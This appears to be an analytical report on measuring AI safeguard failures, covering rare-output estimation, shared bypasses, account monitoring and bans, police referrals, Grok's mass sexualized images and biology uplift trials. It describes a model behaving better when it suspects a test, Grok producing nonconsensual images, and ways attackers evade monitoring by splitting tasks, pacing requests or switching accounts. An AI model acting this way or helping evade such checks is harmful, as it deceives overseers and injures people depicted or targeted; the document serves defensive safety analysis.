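Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without generating thousands of answers. But real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. This is encouraging, but a keyword is a crude sign that an answer contains useful instructions.

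The largest simulated deployment was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Whether that is large enough depends on the number of harmful requests, not total traffic. A system that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day receives 3.65 million a year, which is 3,650 times the size of a 1,000-prompt test. At a million a day, the ratio is 365,000, far larger than any the researchers checked.

Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and future requests come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of request in the same proportions. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model. If they do, the line no longer describes the requests the model receives, and testing more prompts of the old kind won't fix it.

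### Measuring answers too rare to observe

Estimating a very small chance of a harmful answer by repeatedly sampling a model takes a lot of computing. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 answers will include none. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common such rare answers are. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful prompts, none of which used a bypass, and generated 10,000 answers to each.

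| Model | Prompts with a harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest word | Prompts with at least one in 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are much weaker models than the ones in ChatGPT or Claude, and they had no classifiers around them, so the percentages say little about current products. They do show that a test with one answer per prompt can miss large differences. Llama and Qwen tie on the usual test, but Llama gives at least one harmful answer to noticeably more of the prompts. (One answer per prompt is enough to estimate the average miss rate, provided that the model picks words as randomly as it does in use. It isn't enough to find out which prompts are dangerous.)

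To avoid generating 10,000 answers each time, the team used importance sampling, a standard way of estimating rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activations, which made harmful answers much more common. They then generated answers from the unsafe version and corrected for having made them common:

estimated probability = average of [(probability of the answer from the original model ÷ its probability from the unsafe version) × (1 if the answer is harmful, 0 if not)]

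Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those answers. Among 500 answers, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer, so the estimated rate for the original is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. In practice, the correction varies by answer. If the unsafe version is too different from the original, a few answers with huge corrections can dominate the average, so the team mixed the two models and searched for the mixture that gave the most stable estimates.

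The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The evidence is weaker for extremely small probabilities. By the rule of three, 10,000 answers without a harmful one show only that the probability is below about 1 in 3,300, so brute force could not confirm an estimate of 1 in a million.

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, reword the prompts in 25 ordinary, non-adversarial ways. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 1 in 5 with the worst rewording. If such large jumps are common, a test with one wording per topic gives very little evidence of how the system treats that topic. Many people ask the same thing in different words, even when nobody is deliberately trying again.

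The team then used the estimates for about 2,300 reworded prompts to forecast the worst risk among the other 5,400:

P(at least one request above a given risk) = 1 − (share of requests at or below that risk)^n

If 99.9% of requests are at or below the risk in question, a sample of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one above it. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and random selection gave both the same kinds of prompts. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers normally don't have for commercial products. Any mistakes the grader makes carry over into the estimates.

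Physicists and chemists have developed similar techniques for studying events too rare to simulate directly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a tiny model that writes children's stories. The procedure cuts a story off partway, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or discards the new version by a rule that favors unusual text. After many repetitions, the researchers correct for that bias to estimate how often the model would normally write such unusual stories.

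*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports that, with 8 million generated texts, the method reached stories with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion. The properties were a story's reading difficulty and the probability of its wording, both of which a program can calculate exactly. Harmfulness is much harder to score, and the researchers say that applying the method to commercial models will take wide collaboration among experts. Their results are evidence that the mathematics can work for language models, but they don't show whether any assistant is safe.

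Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many partial answers from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift computing power towards the answers that seem likely to end in a harmful result. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety tasks, with both small and large models.

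All three methods start from prompts a researcher already has. They can show that a known prompt is more dangerous than it looked, but they can't predict what users will ask next month. Dorman and colleagues propose combining precise estimates for a few prompts with forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. This combination would still assume that future requests resemble the test prompts.

### What live traffic adds

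Sampling real requests removes some of the guesswork about what people ask, but it is a very inefficient way to find misses. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen answers and found nothing harmful, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three, or 1 million per billion requests. If they found no misses in a test on 3,000 harmful prompts, the upper limit would be only 10 misses a day at the prevalence in the worked example. Reviewers would have to read about 300 million randomly chosen live requests to find 3,000 harmful ones.

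Developers can therefore get more from live traffic by using it to design tests. It shows which kinds of harmful request are common, so developers can weight their test results to match, and it supplies wordings their staff hadn't thought of. OpenAI's voice test, for example, included real prompts. But because OpenAI chose difficult ones, it would need to know how common such conversations are before it could estimate a live failure rate.

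A developer can also replay real tasks with a new model before releasing it, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Sol with 50,319 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. OpenAI was looking for misbehavior by the model itself, such as deception, rather than harmful requests from users, but the same statistics apply. GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for more serious misbehavior, against 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. Neither model received a flag at the next level of severity, but by the rule of three, misbehavior at that level could still occur in up to about 60 of every million such tasks.

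OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers. The replay also wasn't perfectly realistic, since GPT-6 Sol's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 4.8% of the tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. When OpenAI excluded every task in which any compared model showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol still received about 37% fewer serious flags. Suspicion therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement, unless the models had suspicions that they didn't write down.

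After release, a developer can look for misses by having reviewers read the most suspicious answers that got through. Suppose a second, slower classifier picks out 10,000 answers a day, and reviewers read a random 2,000 of them and find 10 harmful ones. The 10,000 then contain about 50, which is an estimated minimum for the day's misses, since there may be others that neither classifier noticed. A test that finds no misses gives a maximum, but it holds only if the test prompts resemble real requests. If the minimum from live traffic is higher than the maximum from the test, the test prompts were too easy or the grader was too lenient.

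Even perfect monitoring would take a long time to confirm a very low miss rate. At 10,000 harmful requests a day, a developer that correctly checked every one would need 300 days without a miss to show that the miss rate is at most one in a million. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been replacing their leading models faster than that, and a new model or a retrained classifier restarts the count.

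## What happens when people try again or share a bypass?

In the worked example, 10,000 harmful requests a day with a 1% miss rate lead to 100 misses a day. That is correct as a long-run average however the misses are spread, if 1% is the miss rate for the requests that actually arrive. But how many people get a harmful answer, and how much the number of misses varies from day to day, depend on whether the errors are independent.

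### One person, many tries

Suppose each try has the same chance p of getting an answer, whatever happened on the others. Someone who tries k times fails every time with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one answer) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Tries | Miss rate 1% | Miss rate 0.1% | Miss rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |

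At a 1% miss rate, if 10,000 people each send one harmful request, about 100 of them get an answer. If 100 people each send 100 requests, there are still about 100 misses, but about 63 of the 100 people get at least one answer. To limit someone's chance of success to 1% over 300 tries, the developer needs a miss rate of about 1 in 30,000. By the rule of three, the developer would have to test about 90,000 harmful prompts without a single miss to confirm that rate.

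Real tries are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of eventually getting an answer. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests have a 10% chance of an answer on each try and the rest have none. The average miss rate is 1%, but if everyone keeps repeating the same request, only a tenth of them will ever succeed. People also learn from refusals. If someone's chance starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each try, they have a better than even chance of an answer within 30 tries, compared with 26% if it stays at 1%.

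Anthropic reports that before Claude Fable 5 launched, an outside partner sent it single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using one of 30 publicly known bypasses, and that it complied with none. In a separate pre-launch test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could go back or start again whenever the safeguards blocked it, which is much closer to what a determined person would do. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models, although most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks.

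### When many people have the same bypass

Errors can also be linked across users. If someone posts a bypass, the miss rate rises for everyone who uses it.

Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 daily harmful requests include a bypass that works half the time. Those 2,000 requests produce 1,000 misses, and the other 8,000 produce 80 at the usual 1% miss rate. The total of 1,080 is almost eleven times the 100 misses we would forecast from the 1% rate, even if a test before release had measured that rate perfectly.

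Linked errors also make the daily total less predictable. With independent errors and a 1% miss rate, nearly every day would have between 80 and 120 misses. A system that missed nothing for 99 days and everything on the hundredth would have the same average, but a test on any of the first 99 days would find no misses.

The damage from a shared bypass depends on how quickly the developer closes it:

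extra misses ≈ harmful requests using the bypass per day × its success rate × days until a fix

In this example, a fix after 3 days allows about 3,000 misses, and a fix after 30 days allows 30,000. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal bypass, one that works on most questions in a field. Its stated goal is to make the remaining ones so slow and costly to use that it can detect and stop them before they spread. After a bypass led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier against that technique.

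Testers recruited by Cunningham and colleagues found one high-risk failure in about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production classifiers, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the previous generation. A high-risk failure is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. These rates measure how often testers discovered such a method, so they can't be used as miss rates. Whoever finds one can use it again or pass it on. The improvement over the previous generation could also be due to chance. If the new system were no better, testers would still have found one failure or none about 12% of the time.

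### A harmful task in harmless parts

A filter can judge every request correctly and still let a harmful task through. If someone splits a forbidden task into ordinary parts, none of the requests is harmful under the policy, so the developer records no misses even if the person then combines the parts.

Splitting a task works only if the parts look ordinary. If each of ten parts has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, the same as any legitimate request, all ten get through 99.5% of the time. If each looks suspicious enough to have a 20% chance, all ten get through only 11% of the time, and the person would have done better with a single request at that same 20% risk. The person also has to know which parts to ask for, which rules out some of the people who need the most help.

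Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because legitimate users send the same ordinary requests. The evidence of harm is in the combination of requests, as it can be with signs of distress. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) makes the same point about violence.

### Judging accounts over time

Developers can counter repeated attempts by judging an account's history as well as its latest request. At a miss rate of 1%, an attacker gets about 99 refusals for every answer. If the developer suspends the account at the third flag, the attacker succeeds only if one of the first three requests gets through. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%, compared with 63% for someone who can try 100 times.

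An account's history can also expose a bypass that usually works. Suppose the classifier catches only one in five requests that use it. Someone who uses it 20 times has a 79% chance of being flagged at least three times. Tasks split across several requests are harder to detect because the parts may not be flagged at all. Software has to examine those requests together.

Legitimate users collect flags too. If someone sends 300 requests a month, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag in a month is 1 − 0.9995^300, or 14%. The chance of three or more is only about 0.05%, but among 100 million such users, that is about 50,000 people a month.

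Those 100 million users would together send a billion requests a day, as in the worked example. The 10,000 harmful requests in that daily total could come from 1,000 people who also send 300 requests a month each. If 10,000 virologists and security researchers each ask 60 sensitive questions a month, and 1 in 4 of those questions is falsely flagged, as in the earlier example, each specialist can expect about 15 flags a month.

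| Flags needed in a month | Ordinary users caught | Specialists caught | Malicious users caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.007% |
| 3 | 50,000 | nearly 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 5 | about 50 | nearly 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

Requiring more flags clears almost all the ordinary users, who were flagged by chance, but hardly any of the specialists. The specialists' flags aren't independent, because the same subject keeps causing them. A developer that banned every account with five flags would therefore ban about ten specialists for every malicious user.

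However, human review becomes practical at this level. The three-flag rule selects about 61,000 accounts a month. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 60 full-time staff, while checking every refusal would take more than 1,000. A reviewer who reads a virologist's questions together can often see that they belong to a research project. Verified access, which loosens safeguards for people whose identity and work the developer has checked, could spare many specialists the review.

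OpenAI's reviewers consider a flagged user's behavior over time and can dismiss a case or pass it on for closer investigation instead of banning the user. Much of this monitoring is offline, after the user has received the answer. An offline check can compare requests sent days apart and may stop the next attempt, but it can't take back an answer.

OpenAI is also automating some account decisions. In October 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. This rule may wrongly flag crime novelists, just as a weapons classifier can wrongly flag virologists.

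### What bans and appeals can show

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. In principle, these figures could show how often its decisions about accounts are wrong.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
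| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The older ones come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and earlier editions of the same report, published in August 2025 and January 2026. The campaign site No AI Lockout relays the appeal figures for late 2025.

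In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 of 11.4 million bans, or 0.4%. If every user who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and Anthropic decided every appeal correctly, 99.6% of the bans were correct. If those who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. Neither assumption is realistic. People who think a ban is unjust are more likely to appeal, but some will open an account elsewhere instead. Reviewers can also wrongly reject an appeal.

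Bans are an even weaker guide to the precision of the classifiers that block harmful requests. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists other reasons for a ban, including opening an account from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service, and the published totals don't separate bans by reason. The 11.4 million bans equal about a fifth of Claude's estimated 56 million monthly users, so many of the banned accounts were probably created in bulk rather than by ordinary customers.

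Bans rose nearly eightfold in six months, while the success rate of appeals more than tripled. Anthropic may have become less accurate in deciding whom to ban, started banning people on grounds that are harder to judge, or become more generous on appeal. It could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the figures for each ground and having a second team review a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

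### Privacy and data retention

To compare requests over time, a developer needs access to past ones. Some businesses had contracts for "zero data retention", under which the developer didn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention of all traffic on models at that level, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. It said this would help it detect new bypasses and attacks spread over many requests, and reduce false positives. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. After 30 days, it would delete the data automatically unless it was conducting a safety investigation or had a legal duty to keep it.

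Suppose a developer deletes flags along with the requests after 30 days and suspends any account with three flags in that time. A patient attacker could avoid suspension by sending one harmful request every 16 days. At a 1% miss rate, that person would make about 23 tries in a year and have a 21% chance of getting at least one answer. This approach is slow and uncertain, but the developer could prevent it by keeping a count of flags for longer than the text of the requests.

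Business customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. In August 2026, OpenAI began testing "Private Safety Processing", which looks for misuse across related requests without OpenAI retaining the customer's data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The next day, Anthropic employee Sholto Douglas described a similar plan, The Stack reported, in which the data would stay on infrastructure the customer controls and Anthropic would supply the automated monitoring. Anthropic dropped the requirement in September, less than three months after introducing it, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now describes zero data retention together with a system called Enterprise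 Frontier Safeguards.

These systems could preserve much of the benefit of account-level monitoring with less loss of privacy, but they also make mistakes harder to find. If OpenAI receives only a signal, its staff can't check whether the flag was false unless the customer shares the conversation.

Governments can demand data that a company has stored. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, 62 of the earlier 75 requests led to disclosure, covering 84 accounts. Those accounts are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but longer retention would give governments more data to request.

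### New accounts and models without accounts

A ban works only if the person can't easily return. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 1% chance per try needs about 69 tries for an even chance of one answer. If each account is banned after three tries, the attacker needs 23 accounts. The ban doesn't reduce the number of tries needed, so its value depends on how much time or money each new account takes. A developer can make new accounts harder to get by asking for a phone number or payment card, but this also deters some legitimate users and collects more personal data.

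The attacker can also use several accounts at once, or several companies' assistants. Three flags on one account may be enough for a suspension, but one flag on each of three accounts looks like three users flagged by mistake unless the developer can link the accounts. Companies that don't share information can't link accounts across their services.

People can avoid account monitoring altogether by using open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy privately. There is no account to ban, and the developer can't withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. Monitoring a public assistant therefore matters most for tasks that open-weight models can't yet do well. For other tasks, a malicious user who is banned may just switch to an open-weight model.

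### When to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI banned the user and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reported OpenAI's account of its decision. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026).

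OpenAI's monitoring found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after a review. She evaded the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police published her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

OpenAI later told Canadian ministers that it had already loosened its threshold for referring accounts to the police. A user no longer had to discuss a target, a means and a time before OpenAI could judge the risk imminent. Under the new rules, it would have referred the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, as Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April for not alerting the police, and British Columbia sued the company in September.

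The victims' families have also sued. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI kept silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands" (Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*). No court has established that this was OpenAI's reason, but the difficulty is real. Suppose 3,000 accounts a year look equally worrying and one belongs to someone who will carry out an attack. If the developer refers them all, police investigate 2,999 people who would not have attacked anyone. If it refers only the 100 most alarming, with an even chance that the attacker is among them, an average of one referral in 200 identifies an attacker, instead of one in 3,000, but the developer misses the attacker half the time.

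A mistaken referral to police can do far more harm than a mistaken refusal. According to the website Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI says it avoids over-enforcement because a police visit can distress the user. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns that a lower, mandatory threshold for referrals could harm privacy, and compares it to having Google monitor emails and report on them (BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). A referral also doesn't guarantee prevention, since police in British Columbia had already dealt with the Tumbler Ridge attacker over her mental health.

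OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about one referral for every 6 million users. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it hasn't said how many led to charges or how many concerned people who posed no danger.

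One of the two cases it cites is still in dispute. Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed information about his chats to the FBI. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI supplied only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

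## How much harm do the missed requests do?

In the worked example, the system answers 100 harmful requests a day. One may ask for a scam email and another for help growing a dangerous virus, but a count of misses gives both the same weight. To compare them, one has to estimate what happens after the answer:

expected harm = misses × chance that the asker acts × added chance of success × damage from a success

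The added chance of success is the chance with the answer minus the chance without it. If someone would succeed 5% of the time with a search engine alone and 6% with the AI's help too, the added chance is 1 percentage point. For someone who would have given up without the answer, the whole chance of success counts as added. The added chance can be negative if the answer contains a mistake that the asker doesn't notice.

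The added chance of success has to be averaged over the people who act on an answer, not over everyone who asks. Suppose 1,000 people get an answer and ten of them act on it. The answer raises each of those ten people's chance of success by 10 percentage points and is useless to the other 990, so it causes one success on average. Averaging the added chance over all 1,000 people would give 0.1 percentage points, and multiplying that by the ten who act would predict only 0.01 successes.

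### Two cases with assumed figures

The table compares a year of misses of two kinds at a large AI company. All the figures are assumptions.

| | Scam messages | Weapon that could kill a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1 million | 100 |
| Chance that the asker acts | 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Added chance of success | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Damage from a success | $500 | 1 million deaths |
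| Successes due to the answers | 2,000 | 0.00001 |
| Expected harm | $1 million | 10 deaths |

Investigators could check the scam figures, because two thousand successful frauds a year leave victims, bank records and police reports. A sample of these cases would show roughly how much money people lost and how many of the messages came from an AI.

Nobody can check the weapon figures this way. At the assumed rates, the answers would cause one attack every 100,000 years, so almost every year would pass with no deaths. By the rule of three, even a century without an attack would show only that the rate is below about 3 attacks per 100 years. That limit is 3,000 times the assumed rate and would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year.

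A developer can estimate the number of misses from tests and traffic, but for weapons the other three factors are guesses. The next table changes all three by a factor of ten and counts each death as $10 million so that the harm can be compared with that of the scams.

| Chance of acting, added chance and damage | Expected deaths a year | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Each ten times lower | 0.01 | $100,000 |
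| As assumed | 10 | $100 million |
| Each ten times higher | 10,000 | $100 billion |

The weapon misses could therefore be a tenth as harmful as the scam misses or 100,000 times as harmful, depending almost wholly on numbers that nobody has measured. If the developer halved the number of weapon misses, each total in the table would fall only by half.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

For some kinds of request, nearly every answer does damage. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photos of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly from its own account, so the asker didn't have to do anything more to cause harm. The chance that an asker would act on the answer and the chance that they would succeed were both close to 1, and the harm grew with the number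 of images.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They give two estimates of how many were sexualized, one by their newspaper, the New York Times, and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that researches online hate and disinformation.

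| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted January 1–7 | random sample of 20,000, made December 29–January 8 |
| What counted | sexualized images of women | sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Share | at least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | about 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to sort its sample. It found 12,995 sexualized images in the sample and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

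With a random sample of 20,000 images, chance would shift CCDH's total by only about 30,000 either way. The two estimates differ mostly because the groups counted different things. CCDH covered two more days, included men and children, and treated a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualized. Its estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less precise because it is scaled up from 101 images in the sample. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

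CCDH did not examine the original photos or prompts, or determine whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its figure of three million is therefore not a count of nonconsensual images. A Trinity College Dublin researcher who read the prompts in a sample of about 500 posts found that nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, The Guardian reported.

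Neither estimate gives a miss rate, because xAI has not published how many requests Grok refused. But if Grok had refused 99% of these requests, users would have had to send 300 million of them in 11 days to get 3 million images. Grok far more likely refused few of them. The episode is therefore evidence of what weak refusal does at scale, rather than of a small error rate multiplied by heavy traffic.

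Many of the images may not have been misses in the sense used here. X said it had zero tolerance for nonconsensual nudity, but it did not announce until mid-January that nobody could ask Grok's X account for images of real people in clothing such as bikinis. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to let users make sexual content in private.

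The harm also continued after the images were made. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For rare, severe harm, the factor researchers have studied most directly is the added chance of success. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers switched off.

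The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a harmless virus that scientists use in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the methods, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, that range corresponds to a change of about −5 to +11 percentage points in the chance of success.

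The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI (range 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

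The models may have held the participants back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND, went through the trial's transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice. In one example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and a 2026 model recommended the right ones. If bad advice was part of the problem, a trial with newer models might find a larger effect. But novices need more than correct advice, and this was a reanalysis of old conversations, not a new trial.

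Biologists disagree about how much inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that it is a weak barrier because the simplest route to biological harm requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, more than the researchers had expected. But over 90% of each group failed to complete the core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory and all materials supplied.

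No trial of this kind could detect the added chance of 1 in 10,000 assumed for the weapon case in the table above. Researchers would need about 97 million novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 6.61%.

### Stronger models and better-equipped attackers

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. The trial tested weaker models on people with no expertise, so its results are consistent with this assessment. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the world-class specialists such a team would need, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

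Its strongest evidence was a planning exercise about protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a strategy. Two of the three teams led by generalists beat all three teams led by specialists in plant disease. The graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five biologists and Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

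These exercises were small, and the teams produced plans but no organisms. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't test whether the designs would work. In a separate trial, five teams without the full range of expertise planned a catastrophic attack with Mythos 5's help, and every plan had critical gaps. No laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' appears to have been published with 2026 models, so how much the strongest current models raise the chance of success is still a matter of judgment.

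Not all outside experts share Anthropic's concern. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk relatively limited, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says AI amplifies existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. On her view, the most worrying missed requests are those from trained people with laboratories.

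The chance that an asker acts is even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for risky biology. One group was planning to adapt bird flu to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so even someone who read the whole conversation could be unsure what the scientists intended. In India, police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look up how to make the poison ricin. According to Digi24, it isn't clear whether the answers helped them.

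If no attack follows a period without safeguards, that is also poor evidence that the gap was harmless. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's contractors had 133 million chats with its models without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Suppose that 1 chat in 100,000 contained a harmful request, that the model answered all of them, and that the assumed weapon figures applied. The expected number of attacks would be about 1/7,500. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the public, but even if this estimate were a hundred times too low, the most likely result would still be no attack.

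### Does a miss matter if the answer is available elsewhere?

A common argument against refusals is that a determined person can find the same information in a library, on a website or from another AI, so the answer adds almost nothing to their chance of success. Since the formula multiplies its factors, the expected harm is then also close to zero, however many misses there are. This is right for many requests; an encyclopedia paragraph on how locks work, for example, helps a burglar very little.

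One reply is that finding information is different from using it. The facts may be spread over dozens of papers, in terms a beginner doesn't know, and an AI can assemble them, adapt them to the available equipment and help when a step fails. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by comparing novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, using biology problems that people solve on a computer. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

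That result is strong evidence that AI helps with work on paper even when people already have the internet. In the laboratory, where the control group also had the internet, Hong and colleagues found no clear advantage from AI on the main outcome. The argument from availability is therefore weaker for planning an attack than for carrying one out, at least for novices with 2025 models.

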